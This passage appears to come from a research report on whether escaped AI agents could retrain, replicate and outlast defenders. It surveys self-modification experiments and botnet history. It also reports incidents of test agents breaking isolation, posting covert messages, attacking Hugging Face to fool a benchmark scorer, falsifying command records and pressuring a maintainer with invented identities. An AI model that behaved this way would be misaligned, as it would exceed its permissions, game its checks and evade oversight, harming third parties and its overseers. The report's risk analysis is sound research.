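Training only on successful answers can narrow the mix of methods much faster. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and they work 90% and 80% of the time. If each new model trains only on the previous model's successes, the first method makes up 91% of its answers after 20 rounds (own arithmetic). This raises its overall success rate, but the agent would then usually fail on a machine where only the second method works.

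However, an escaped agent wouldn't learn only from itself. When it runs a command, the computer's response is new information from outside the model. It could also mix in text that people wrote, or the records of other models. Collapse therefore seems a serious risk for an agent that grades its own essays, but a much smaller one for an agent that keeps only scripts that have run.

### What people supplied

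The table applies the four questions from the start of this report to each experiment. It covers Fan and colleagues' two studies together because their setups were similar.

| Experiment | Who supplied the tasks? | Where did the feedback come from? | Who supplied the hardware? | Who decided what to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | Researchers | Programming problems with automatic checks | Researchers | Researchers chose coding; agents chose changes to their code |
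| Zweiger and colleagues (SEAL) | Researchers | Questions with known answers | Researchers | Researchers chose the passages; the model chose what to write about them |
| Hebbar and colleagues (SIA) | Researchers | An automatic check for each task | Researchers, using rented H100s | Researchers chose the task; Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose scaffold edits or training |
| Zhang and Li | Researchers | Known answers to hidden problems | Researchers, with eight GPUs | Researchers chose mathematics and suggested a type of edit; the model wrote it |
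| Fan and colleagues | Researchers | Known answers, or the game's record of completed tasks | Researchers, with one GPU for a session | Researchers asked for a repair; the model found the cause and wrote the edit |
| Rank and colleagues (PostTrainBench) | Researchers | Scores on a named benchmark | Researchers, with one H100 for 10 hours | Researchers chose the benchmark; the agent chose the data and method |

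Hardware is probably the easiest of these to replace. The successful household session took 7.7 hours on one GPU, and a PostTrainBench run takes at most 10 hours. An agent could rent a GPU for that long, or perhaps finish the work on a stolen one before the owner noticed. Scaffold edits don't need a GPU for training, though testing each new version takes money or computing time.

An escaped agent could find many tasks and answers online. Zhang and Li took their problems from a public collection, and 14,738 remained after they removed duplicates and overlaps with well-known tests. An agent with a 27-billion-parameter model could therefore repeat much of their experiment. It would be copying a procedure that people designed, but it could run that procedure without their help.

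In each of these experiments, people had decided that a higher score was worth having. An escaped agent would have to decide for itself whether raising its mathematics score by a percentage point was worth the time and the risk of discovery. Practical jobs, such as getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device, would give it clearer feedback and a more obvious benefit.

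## What modified copies keep and lose

An agent that retrains itself may end up with different goals and lose some of its abilities. It can avoid both problems by copying its weights exactly, but then the copies are no more capable than the original.

### Why an agent might refuse to retrain itself

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI agent would have good reason not to improve itself. Many accounts of dangerous AI assume that such an agent would improve itself as soon as it could, since more ability helps with almost any goal. Salib adds that words like "want" can be read as metaphors, because the argument only needs an agent that acts as if it had goals.

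In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips. During training it mostly makes them by bending metal, and it ends up valuing the bending itself. If it then retrains with the same reward, the new version may find that casting paper clips is faster and end up valuing casting. The developers would call this an improvement, but the old version would have a more capable rival for its metal. It couldn't prevent this by copying its real goal into the new version, because that goal is spread across billions of weights and nobody knows how to find it.

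Salib argues that even exact copies can have conflicting goals. If the goal is "as much metal as possible bent by me", "me" refers to a different agent in each copy, so the copies compete. He thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a model for what it does itself.

Whether an agent would hesitate to improve itself depends on which abilities it gains first. Salib thinks seeing the danger is easiest, improving an AI is harder, and making sure the improved AI keeps the right goals is hardest. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might turn on its maker, but only a few can build a better AI, and nobody has solved the last problem. An agent able to retrain itself would therefore know the danger before it knew how to avoid it, and Salib predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would rather not improve themselves further for a while.

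An agent can know an argument without acting on it, though. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models edited their own weights when researchers asked them to. Those models may have no lasting goals to protect, so the result doesn't refute Salib's argument, but it suggests that the argument has little bearing on agents like them.

Readers of Salib's shorter forum version suggested several ways around the problem. An agent could begin with changes that seem safe, such as faster hardware or better tools. It could make copies that delete themselves after finishing a task, so that none has time to drift far. Or it could retrain in small steps, check the result of each, and restore a backup if something had changed. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly predicts that AI systems will begin with a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which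 they could still trust.

Salib accepts that some changes are safer but expects them to bring smaller gains. He also points out that a successor with new goals wouldn't want to restore the backup, which is a problem for an agent that overwrites itself. An agent with many copies could retrain one in isolation and let the others decide whether to keep it, although they would still need a test that the new version couldn't fool.

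Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue on philosophical grounds that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Once an agent has given up a goal, it no longer has any reason to pursue it, so it never fails to do what its current goals require. This may be right about rationality but of little help in predicting behaviour, since an agent that plans ahead will still usually find that keeping a goal makes the goal more likely to be achieved.

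Salib's argument is weakest for the changes an escaped agent could most easily make, such as notes, scaffold edits and small fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on its own records might even help preserve its character. In *Subliminal Learning*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers had a model made to prefer owls write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model began to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way. However, both models came from the same original, so the result gives much less reason to expect fine-tuning to preserve an agent's character when it moves to a different model.

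Even if most agents held back, selection might favour the few that didn't, as long as retraining really helped them spread.

### Why exact copies don't evolve

Evolution needs differences that offspring inherit, and perfect copying produces none. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, adds that selection can remove these differences. Most random changes do harm, so a lineage that makes fewer of them tends to leave more working offspring. Unlike living things, a program that copies a file can reduce its copying errors to zero.

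Hintze, who studies artificial life, compares five ways for a language model to reproduce. The Fudan researchers and others had already demonstrated the simplest, and he tested three of the others.

| Way of reproducing | What the new model inherits | Where changes come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | All the weights | Nowhere | Replicates but can't evolve |
| Train a new model from a text "genome" | The text | Errors in writing the text out | Selection improves it; unselected parts drift |
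| Copy the weights with random changes | The altered weights | The random changes | Dies out, stops changing or stalls |
| Teach a new model | The genome and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text out | Genome passes on well, knowledge only partly |
| Copy the weights, then fine-tune | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

### Models that rebuild themselves from text

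In the second method, the genome is a short computer program that builds a new model and trains it to output the program's own text. A fixed environment then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and runs the output as the next program. If the model gets a character wrong, the next program inherits the mistake.

The first such model had about 1.2 million weights. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of its 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mistake in the others broke the program. One faulty copy saved the finished model under a garbled name, so the environment couldn't find it. When Hintze added comments to the program, mistakes appeared in them and passed to later generations. These mistakes were harmless because the computer ignores comments.

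To see whether selection could improve the copying, he built a deliberately bad copier with about 27,000 weights. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model in a population of 100 got the same computing budget, B. Its own training used up C and each child cost R, so the number of children it could have was

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

The first model had a budget of 40 trillion operations. Training took 15.6 trillion and each child took 1 trillion, so it could have 24 children. A program drew the next generation at random from all the children. This favored models that took fewer operations to train, because they could have more children, and accurate models, because their children were more likely to work.

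After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two accidental changes explain the gain in copying accuracy. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of settings. One made the network slightly wider, and the other raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Hintze had deliberately set that rate low, so an easy improvement was available. The models had improved only at copying, and because they copied more accurately, later generations varied far less.

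An earlier version of the experiment rewarded fast training without checking whether the children worked. By generation 17, a model that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its children couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### What selection ignores

Hintze also followed three single lines of descent over many more steps, keeping the fittest child each time. In one, the genome carried 64 letters that controlled the paddle in a simple game, where it had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The starting letters handled 47.5% of blocks correctly. Within 8 steps, the lineage passed 77.5%, the limit for controllers that don't use the game's small memory. At step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one GPU, it handled every block correctly.

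This is real adaptation, but it relied heavily on code in the first genome that was written to vary those 64 letters and leave the rest alone. An ordinary search program with no language model improved the letters about as quickly, so the model added nothing to the search itself.

Meanwhile, everything that selection ignored began to decay. Another lineage carried a short story, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 over 300 steps. A third carried 100 facts, and after 300 steps it could answer 84 of the questions about them. Even the game-playing lineage decayed in part. An early mistake doubled the cost of a copy in two of the three models tested, and at step 97 the code that varied the letters damaged itself and could no longer write three of the twelve letters it used.

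An escaped agent that reproduced this way might get better at surviving but lose skills it didn't need to survive, and perhaps its original goals. It might also lose the ability to produce useful variation, as the game-playing lineage had started to. But an agent that copies its weights file doesn't introduce these copying errors, so this drift is a risk of repeated retraining rather than of replication in general.

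### Random changes to the weights

In the third method, the model's text is a program that copies the model's weights and changes a few at random. These models had 10,761 weights and played the same falling-block game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

Scores rose from 50% to an average between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them. Another 12 stopped changing because a mutation had turned the line that alters the weights into a comment, so the computer skipped it and every copy was exact. Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

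The freezing is the best evidence for his claim that evolution in these replicators can stop itself, but it doesn't show that an agent would fail to improve by fine-tuning. Random changes affect both the copying code and the game controller, while fine-tuning uses examples to calculate which changes should help. An agent could also keep its copying program in an ordinary file, where changes to the weights wouldn't break it.

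### Teaching a real model's child

Only one of Hintze's experiments used a real pre-trained language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is much smaller than the models in the replication tests. This parent model generated a large amount of text, and a child model that started with random weights was trained on it. The child also learned from the probability the parent assigned to each possible next token, which is much more informative than the text alone.

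After about 2 billion tokens, which took two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a good gaming card, the child could reproduce its genome well. It had learned much less of everything else. Hintze measured this on seven benchmarks as

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

If guessing would score 25% and the parent scores 55%, a child that scores 35% has recovered a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. The real child recovered roughly that share on average. Hintze's best estimate is that recovery would level off at about 41% with more training, but a straight line fits the results equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain. He measured only one generation and expects each later one to lose more.

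An agent that holds its own weights would have little reason to reproduce this way, since copying the file is quicker and loses nothing. The method might be more useful to an agent that rents its model and can't copy the weights. But providers don't normally reveal the full set of probabilities that the child learned from, and an open-weight model would be a much better starting point than random weights.

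The models that were cheap enough to rebuild also couldn't have designed the process. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genomes and ran the experiments under Hintze's supervision. When Hintze gave other models a description of the environment, five of nine leading models wrote a genome whose offspring could reproduce. Two open-weight models also did, the smaller with 27 billion parameters, but none of the 18 models he ran locally did.

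An escaped agent would most likely copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy, a method Hintze didn't test. The copy would keep nearly everything the parent had learned and would need only one fine-tuning run. Copies could also inherit different training texts, and selection could act on those differences. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and knows of no study in which models inherit, vary and select their training texts. His results therefore don't cover the most relevant case, and most of them come from models with between ten thousand and about a million weights, which had learned little beyond their own genome. He thinks someone could already breed a tiny replicator to exploit a particular security flaw, but that would be closer to a conventional worm than to a capable agent.

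### A persona that directed its own transfer

An agent that switches to a new model may only need to pass on its character, since the new model already knows language and programming. One group of researchers tried passing on a persona, a consistent way for a model to talk and describe itself. They took the persona from Reddit, where people had been sharing prompts that made chatbots speak of "awakening" and "becoming".

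The researchers first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it took to the persona readily. The persona, running on this model, then planned its transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained how fine-tuning works and asked the persona what a successor should keep.
2. Sonnet turned the answers into a specification, which included topics, essential behaviours and things to avoid.
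3. Sonnet played the user in 50 conversations that followed the specification, and the persona replied.
4. The ordinary GPT-4o was fine-tuned on those conversations alone.

The researchers later used the same 50 conversations to fine-tune Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

The persona chose what to preserve, but people picked the persona, prepared a model that suited it, designed the procedure and provided access to fine-tuning. Sonnet, a more capable model, did most of the practical work. An escaped agent could perhaps do Sonnet's part itself, but the experiment doesn't test that.

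To measure fidelity, the researchers asked each model to rate seven descriptions of what it might be, from −2 to +2. The score was the rating for the persona's description minus the average rating for the other six. Without any persona prompt, ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the model that people had prepared scored +0.88, and the one the persona had planned scored +1.38. Llama rose only from +0.25 to +0.42, perhaps because the conversations were in GPT-4o's style and may have been a poor fit for it.

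In a second test, the original persona saw pairs of answers to 50 questions and had to pick its own. When the other answers came from the new GPT-4o with the persona prompt, the original was right 58% of the time, which could easily be guessing. When they came from Llama with the prompt, it was right 52% of the time, the same as when both answers came from the original.

The prompt accounted for much of this apparently near-perfect transfer. Without it, the original could tell the new GPT-4o from itself 98% of the time. With it, even a GPT-4o with no extra training passed as the original in 39 of 50 cases, so the original evidently rated that version's answers as more like itself than its own. In an earlier round it had preferred an exaggerated Llama version, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn it against caricatures. Fifty questions are also too few to rule out a modest difference,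 since a 58% result fits a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 72% (own arithmetic).

### What survives a change of model

The persona experiment suggests that the agent could change models with little training, since it used only fifty conversations. Unlike Hintze's child, the agent wouldn't lose most of its knowledge, because a downloaded model doesn't start from random weights.

However, the experiment measured how a model described itself and how it sounded. It didn't test whether the new model would make the same decisions when money or survival was at stake, and a successor could speak exactly like the agent while pursuing different goals.

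Salib's worry is therefore strongest for switching to a new open-weight model, the change that would improve an escaped agent most. The new model would have whatever tendencies its developer trained into it, and the agent would have to judge whether it still had the same goals after the switch. The persona was a poor judge even of its own writing. An agent could judge more reliably by giving the new model realistic tasks and comparing its choices with the old model's, but a model that noticed the test might behave differently once it was over.

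If an escaped agent rented access to its model and the provider withdrew that model, the agent would have to switch to another one or stop running, even if it had concluded that switching would put its goals at risk. Something similar happened to the awakened personas that users spread on GPT-4o by sharing prompts. OpenAI trained its models against the personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The prompts are still available, but users who tried to move their personas to other models generally couldn't reproduce them well.

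## What incidents with deployed agents show

OpenAI could take GPT-4o away from people who were attached to its personas because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Most of the agents that have so far attacked or misused real systems also ran on computers that a company or a government institute controlled. They were being tested there and reached other people's systems from those computers. None of these agents had escaped in the strict sense, since the people running the tests could stop them. But nobody had prepared the other people's systems for the tests, so these incidents can show kinds of adaptation that experiments with planted flaws would miss.

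### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a store of software packages they all used.

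About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them were trying to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

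### What later agents gained from earlier ones

Ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a compressed file of notes. The new agent read that the founder had already inspected some source code, so it skipped that job and then organised the work of hundreds of other agents. The agents arranged this transfer of notes themselves, whereas people had arranged for copies to inherit notes in Anthropic's replication test.

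Discoveries spread quickly among the agents. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another reproduced the result and posted it, and by that afternoon the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack had risen from about 20% to over 90%. Selection among copies would have taken several generations to spread the method that far.

The agents also improved how they worked together. When the board became too crowded to read easily, one agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea, and others began to copy it. After a mix-up over identities on July 13, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures. A later group of agents found the old board and took up signing too, so the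 practice outlasted many of the agents that had started it.

Some agents found a way to report back after they had stopped, which a deleted copy normally can't do. They left behind small programs that would send a message to the board when the scoring program ran. Most of these attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring program. The attempts didn't help the agents with their own tasks and sometimes put those tasks at risk. Other agents pressed them to go ahead, usually choosing ones that had little computing budget left or believed they had already failed.

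Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. They found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the agents had not found the general way of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

Apart from one change to the scaffold, the agents only adapted their tactics and shared knowledge. Some agents replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the record could show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain false entries made this way, all small and apparently tests. The change could have helped an agent hide its actions, but it didn't make the agent better at anything else. Wijk and colleagues report no change to the weights.

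### A mistake that 1,200 agents shared

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get around it and attacked another company in the attempt.

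An agent could test the belief only by submitting a flag and learning its score, but submitting ended its run. The agents did better when evidence was easy to get. Their computers sometimes reset without warning, and one early theory was that they were short of memory. The group dropped that theory after other agents reported resets on machines with plenty of free memory. But an agent later mistook two waves of resets for a regular pattern and persuaded others to hurry their plans before a third wave, which didn't come when it had predicted.

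Similarly, if one copy of an escaped agent guessed wrongly why defenders had found another copy, its notes could mislead all the others.

### What the agents kept after a wipe

OpenAI had already interrupted an earlier group of agents that were communicating through the same kind of package store. The agents gained full administrator access to the store on June 26. On July 4 their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI fixed the weakness that had given them access, and on July 6 it replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages.

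New agents started on the evening of July 7. Within 20 hours some were again leaving messages for each other, and by July 13 agents had regained administrator credentials. Wiping the board destroyed what the agents had learned, but the new agents soon rebuilt it, probably because their model was already able and inclined to do so.

This is one case, however, and the new agents may have been more capable or had more time than the old ones. The recovery also depended on OpenAI starting thousands of new agents. An escaped population that lost both its notes and most of its copies would have no one to restart it.

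The incident provides much less evidence about how the agents would have coped with a determined defender. Early on July 12, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

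### Agents that wrote to their other copies

On July 28, AISI noticed unexpected traffic leaving one of its tests. According to Xataka's *Ser el más malote de la clase parece el marketing perfecto*, a Spanish account of the case, AISI had run the same hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

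One Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting another identity. The agent was adapting to a suspicious human, which is closer to what an escaped agent would face than anything in the replication experiments.

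In another run, a second Mythos 5 agent posted public messages offering to work with other copies attempting the same challenge, and included instructions for using accounts it had left behind. This resembles the message board, but Xataka doesn't report that any copy used the accounts.

An agent's note has an effect only if a later agent acts on it. OpenAI disclosed in September that an unreleased model in its Astra family had added new instructions for itself to a summary of a half-finished coding task, writing that it didn't answer to companies or governments. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that the model then went back to work, never mentioned the instructions and showed no observable change in behaviour. Though they may read as sinister, these instructions had far less effect than the note from the founder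 of the message board, which was mostly about work already done.

### Agents that switched models

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in September 2026 that agents had switched to a different underlying model without being told to. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) calls this "agentic self-modification". The agents were being tested in a laboratory, not used by customers.

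An escaped agent could afford to switch to a better model if it thought of doing so, and Irregular's report suggests that some agents would. But Collins doesn't say how often the agents switched or whether they performed better afterwards. An agent might change models because the old one was slow or had refused a request, and could end up with a weaker one. To show that an agent had improved itself this way, Irregular would have to compare the agent's results before and after the switch on tasks that the agent hadn't used to choose the new model.

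### Malware that asks a model for new code

Criminals and spies have tried a different arrangement, in which an ordinary malicious program contacts a rented model when it needs new code. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described several such programs in November 2025. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to use Google's Gemini to rewrite its own source code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour.

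The program's author had disabled the function that would have replaced its old code with the new, and Google judged that the program couldn't yet break into a victim's device or network. Even a working version would have changed only its appearance, like the agent in Segerie's fingerprint example.

A Russian state hacking group used PROMPTSTEAL, another program in the same Google report, against Ukraine. The program queried an open-weight Qwen model, hosted online, for commands to collect files and information from infected computers, but it didn't rewrite itself. In February 2026 Google described a third program, HONESTCUE, which used Gemini to write the code for its next stage. People had built all three programs and decided what each would request from its model.

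Unlike the prototype worm from Toronto, these programs also depended on accounts that a company could close. OpenAI has a stronger reason to think that programs that depend on such accounts are vulnerable. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess this, but they think OpenAI's cyber filters, which were off during the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

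### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers models from February and March 2026, bears on whether agents could start and sustain a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without their developer's permission. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that would take eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 incidents of misbehaviour that METR analysed involved deception, but only five involved actions that could have fooled users who looked more closely. METR also found that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts. This suggests that starting a rogue deployment would have been easier for agents at that time than sustaining one, since a single bad decision could expose it. The Hugging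 Face agents, a few months later, were much better organised, but they also attracted attention, first by causing an outage and then by breaking into a company that noticed.

### Retraining outside human control

None of these incidents involved an agent retraining itself outside human control. The nearest results come from laboratories. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues published their work on models that edit their own weights. The same month, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) described another case, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a smaller model's weights and that model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Researchers set up both experiments, and the model in Fan and colleagues' study had no internet access.

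Agents' behaviour can still affect their successors' weights if a developer trains on it. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that used a board solved more tasks or cheated more successfully, reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit of looking for one, and wiping the board wouldn't remove that habit. But OpenAI would have carried out the training, and nobody has shown that the habit arose this way. One OpenAI researcher suggested a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had deliberately trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

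The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover such checks, and before they published, OpenAI removed some details about how it had trained the research model.

### How far the record can be trusted

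Only a handful of cases exist, and nearly all come from tests of hacking ability in which the testers had turned off some safeguards. Agents in ordinary use may be less inclined to attack anything and have fewer chances to do so. The agents in these tests did well at finding new tactics, but a developer or an institute paid for their computers, their largest expense, so none of them had to find money or hardware.

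We also know only about the agents that somebody caught. OpenAI investigated the earlier board after the agents had overloaded its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A small group of agents that sent fewer messages might never have been noticed, so we can't rule out from the public record that such a group exists and is slowly improving.

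Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. Irregular mistakenly connected a supposedly closed test environment to the internet, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then attacked real targets. According to Xataka, Irregular has refused to say whether the mistake affected any other clients, and no rule requires it to. The Record notes that Irregular's own blog post examines only one of the incidents.

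Even the Hugging Face investigation, by far the most detailed, relied on OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, and could remove anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and say that, apart from a few removals that they mark, nothing important to their conclusions was hidden. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the agents lied.

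The incidents were also short. The main board was active for less than five days of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. That was long enough to see a trick spread, but not to see whether agents keep recovering as defenders fix one weakness after another. Researchers, including OpenAI's own, also can't compare a late agent from the board with a fresh copy, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model.

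## How fast defences change

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents had to survive for long against people trying to remove them. Older self-spreading programs did, some for years. A conventional worm can use only the attacks its author built in, so worms show how long a program can last without finding new openings. A frozen agent should do somewhat better, because it can use its existing abilities to look for new ones. It declines only if defenders close openings faster than it finds them.

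### Conficker kept spreading without its author

Conficker infected Windows computers and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one person or group controls. Attackers knew about the flaw it used before Conficker appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, mentions a report of another malicious program using the flaw on a South Korean computer by August 20, 2008. Microsoft released a patch on October 23, and Conficker appeared 29 days later. In January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still didn't have the patch.

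The worm's author, who may have been several people, released five versions in less than five months. Infected computers looked for updates at 250 new web addresses a day, and the author needed to register only one. A group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking all 250 in advance. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group blocked most of those too.

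People did all of this adapting. The worm's author also had to get each new version onto machines that already had an old one, and the defenders concentrated on blocking that step. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that two small errors by the defenders in March 2009 let the worm's author update part of the botnet. The Rendon Group puts the number of updated computers at nearly a million. An escaped agent that improved one copy of itself would likewise have to get the improvement to its other copies.

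The last version of Conficker came out in April 2009, and the worm went on spreading without further changes. Asghari and colleagues studied it in 62 countries, using records of infected machines' attempts to contact the worm's author. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after the patch came out, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. In the median country they then fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months (own arithmetic). Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared. Countries with national centres for cleaning up infected computers did no better than the rest.

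Some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author could no longer use it, so they might act faster against a more dangerous program. But they would still have to deal with owners who rarely maintain their machines. Asghari and colleagues found Conficker at 15% of the internet addresses where they found GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet. Part of this overlap may come from several machines sharing an address, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Both figures are high given that each program had infected only a small share of internet users.

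### Botnets with people behind them

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected routers, cameras and other household devices. Its source code soon became public, and other programmers have built on it ever since. Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* calls Aisuru, the botnet that Kimwolf came from, a "TurboMirai" botnet. Moobot, another descendant, survived a US operation against it in 2024. Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, describes an exposed server that held Moobot's code and records of active attacks. Mirai's design has lasted much longer than any one network of infected devices, but only because people kept adapting it.

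Kimwolf had a much shorter life. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) dates its start to October 2025, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says Kimwolf's operators had moved to Android TV boxes by about August. In December, defenders twice took down the internet addresses it depended on. The developers then added backup ways for infected devices to reach them, and Unit 42 found this new version, the seventh, on February 3, 2026.

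On January 2, a security company had also disclosed the flaw that let Kimwolf spread so quickly. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets copied Kimwolf's method and began competing for the same devices. On March 19, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives*.

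Kimwolf therefore lasted five to seven months before the authorities seized its servers. They could end it because the infected devices took orders from those servers and because there was somebody to arrest. An agent that carried its own weights might not depend on central servers or have anyone behind it to arrest. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

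Sality, a botnet that started in 2003, had no central server either. Its infected machines kept lists of one another and passed on instructions. TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* quotes the security company CrowdStrike as saying that infections renewed themselves without effort from the operator. Every 40 minutes, each machine checked whether the others on its list were still online. Sality ran for 23 years before CrowdStrike used these checks to replace the real entries with its own servers. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet's 23-year run* (2026) reports that this cut the operator off from more than 15,000 machines.

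A network without a centre can therefore be taken down if its members communicate in the same way for long enough. An agent that can't adapt could be vulnerable to this, while one that can might change its method before defenders understood it. Sality's machines relied on an operator for new orders, but copies of an AI agent could decide what to do on their own. Cutting the copies off from one another would stop them sharing lessons but might not stop them spreading.

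People can also rebuild a network that defenders have exposed. LapDogs is a network of hacked routers and rented servers that Chinese state hackers use to hide where their attacks come from. According to Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026), its operators had it running on new servers within a month of the old ones going offline. The operators had reused a file name, which led researchers to the new servers, and had kept the same unusual settings. The researchers wrote that "threat actors are human beings and it is difficult to change behavior."

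Copies of one AI model may be even more predictable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early version of an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name. Defenders who learned the habits of one copy might recognise many others. An agent could tell its copies to vary their names and settings, but it would first have to notice what they had in common.

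### How long patches take

Conficker's record suggests that most owners install a patch fairly soon and the rest take years. Assuming a steady rate of patching, the share of computers without Microsoft's patch halved every 40 to 60 days at first (own arithmetic). Infections later took 18 months to halve because the remaining owners were slow to patch. These figures are old, and Windows now installs most updates automatically, so they probably understate how quickly well-run computers are patched today.

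Most of the machines infected with Conficker, which was no longer changing, were in homes. In the countries without national clean-up centres, about 81% of infected machines in 2010 were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, rather than those of companies, universities or governments. There are more computers in homes, so this doesn't prove that organisations patched faster. Organisations have neglected devices too, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and company networks.

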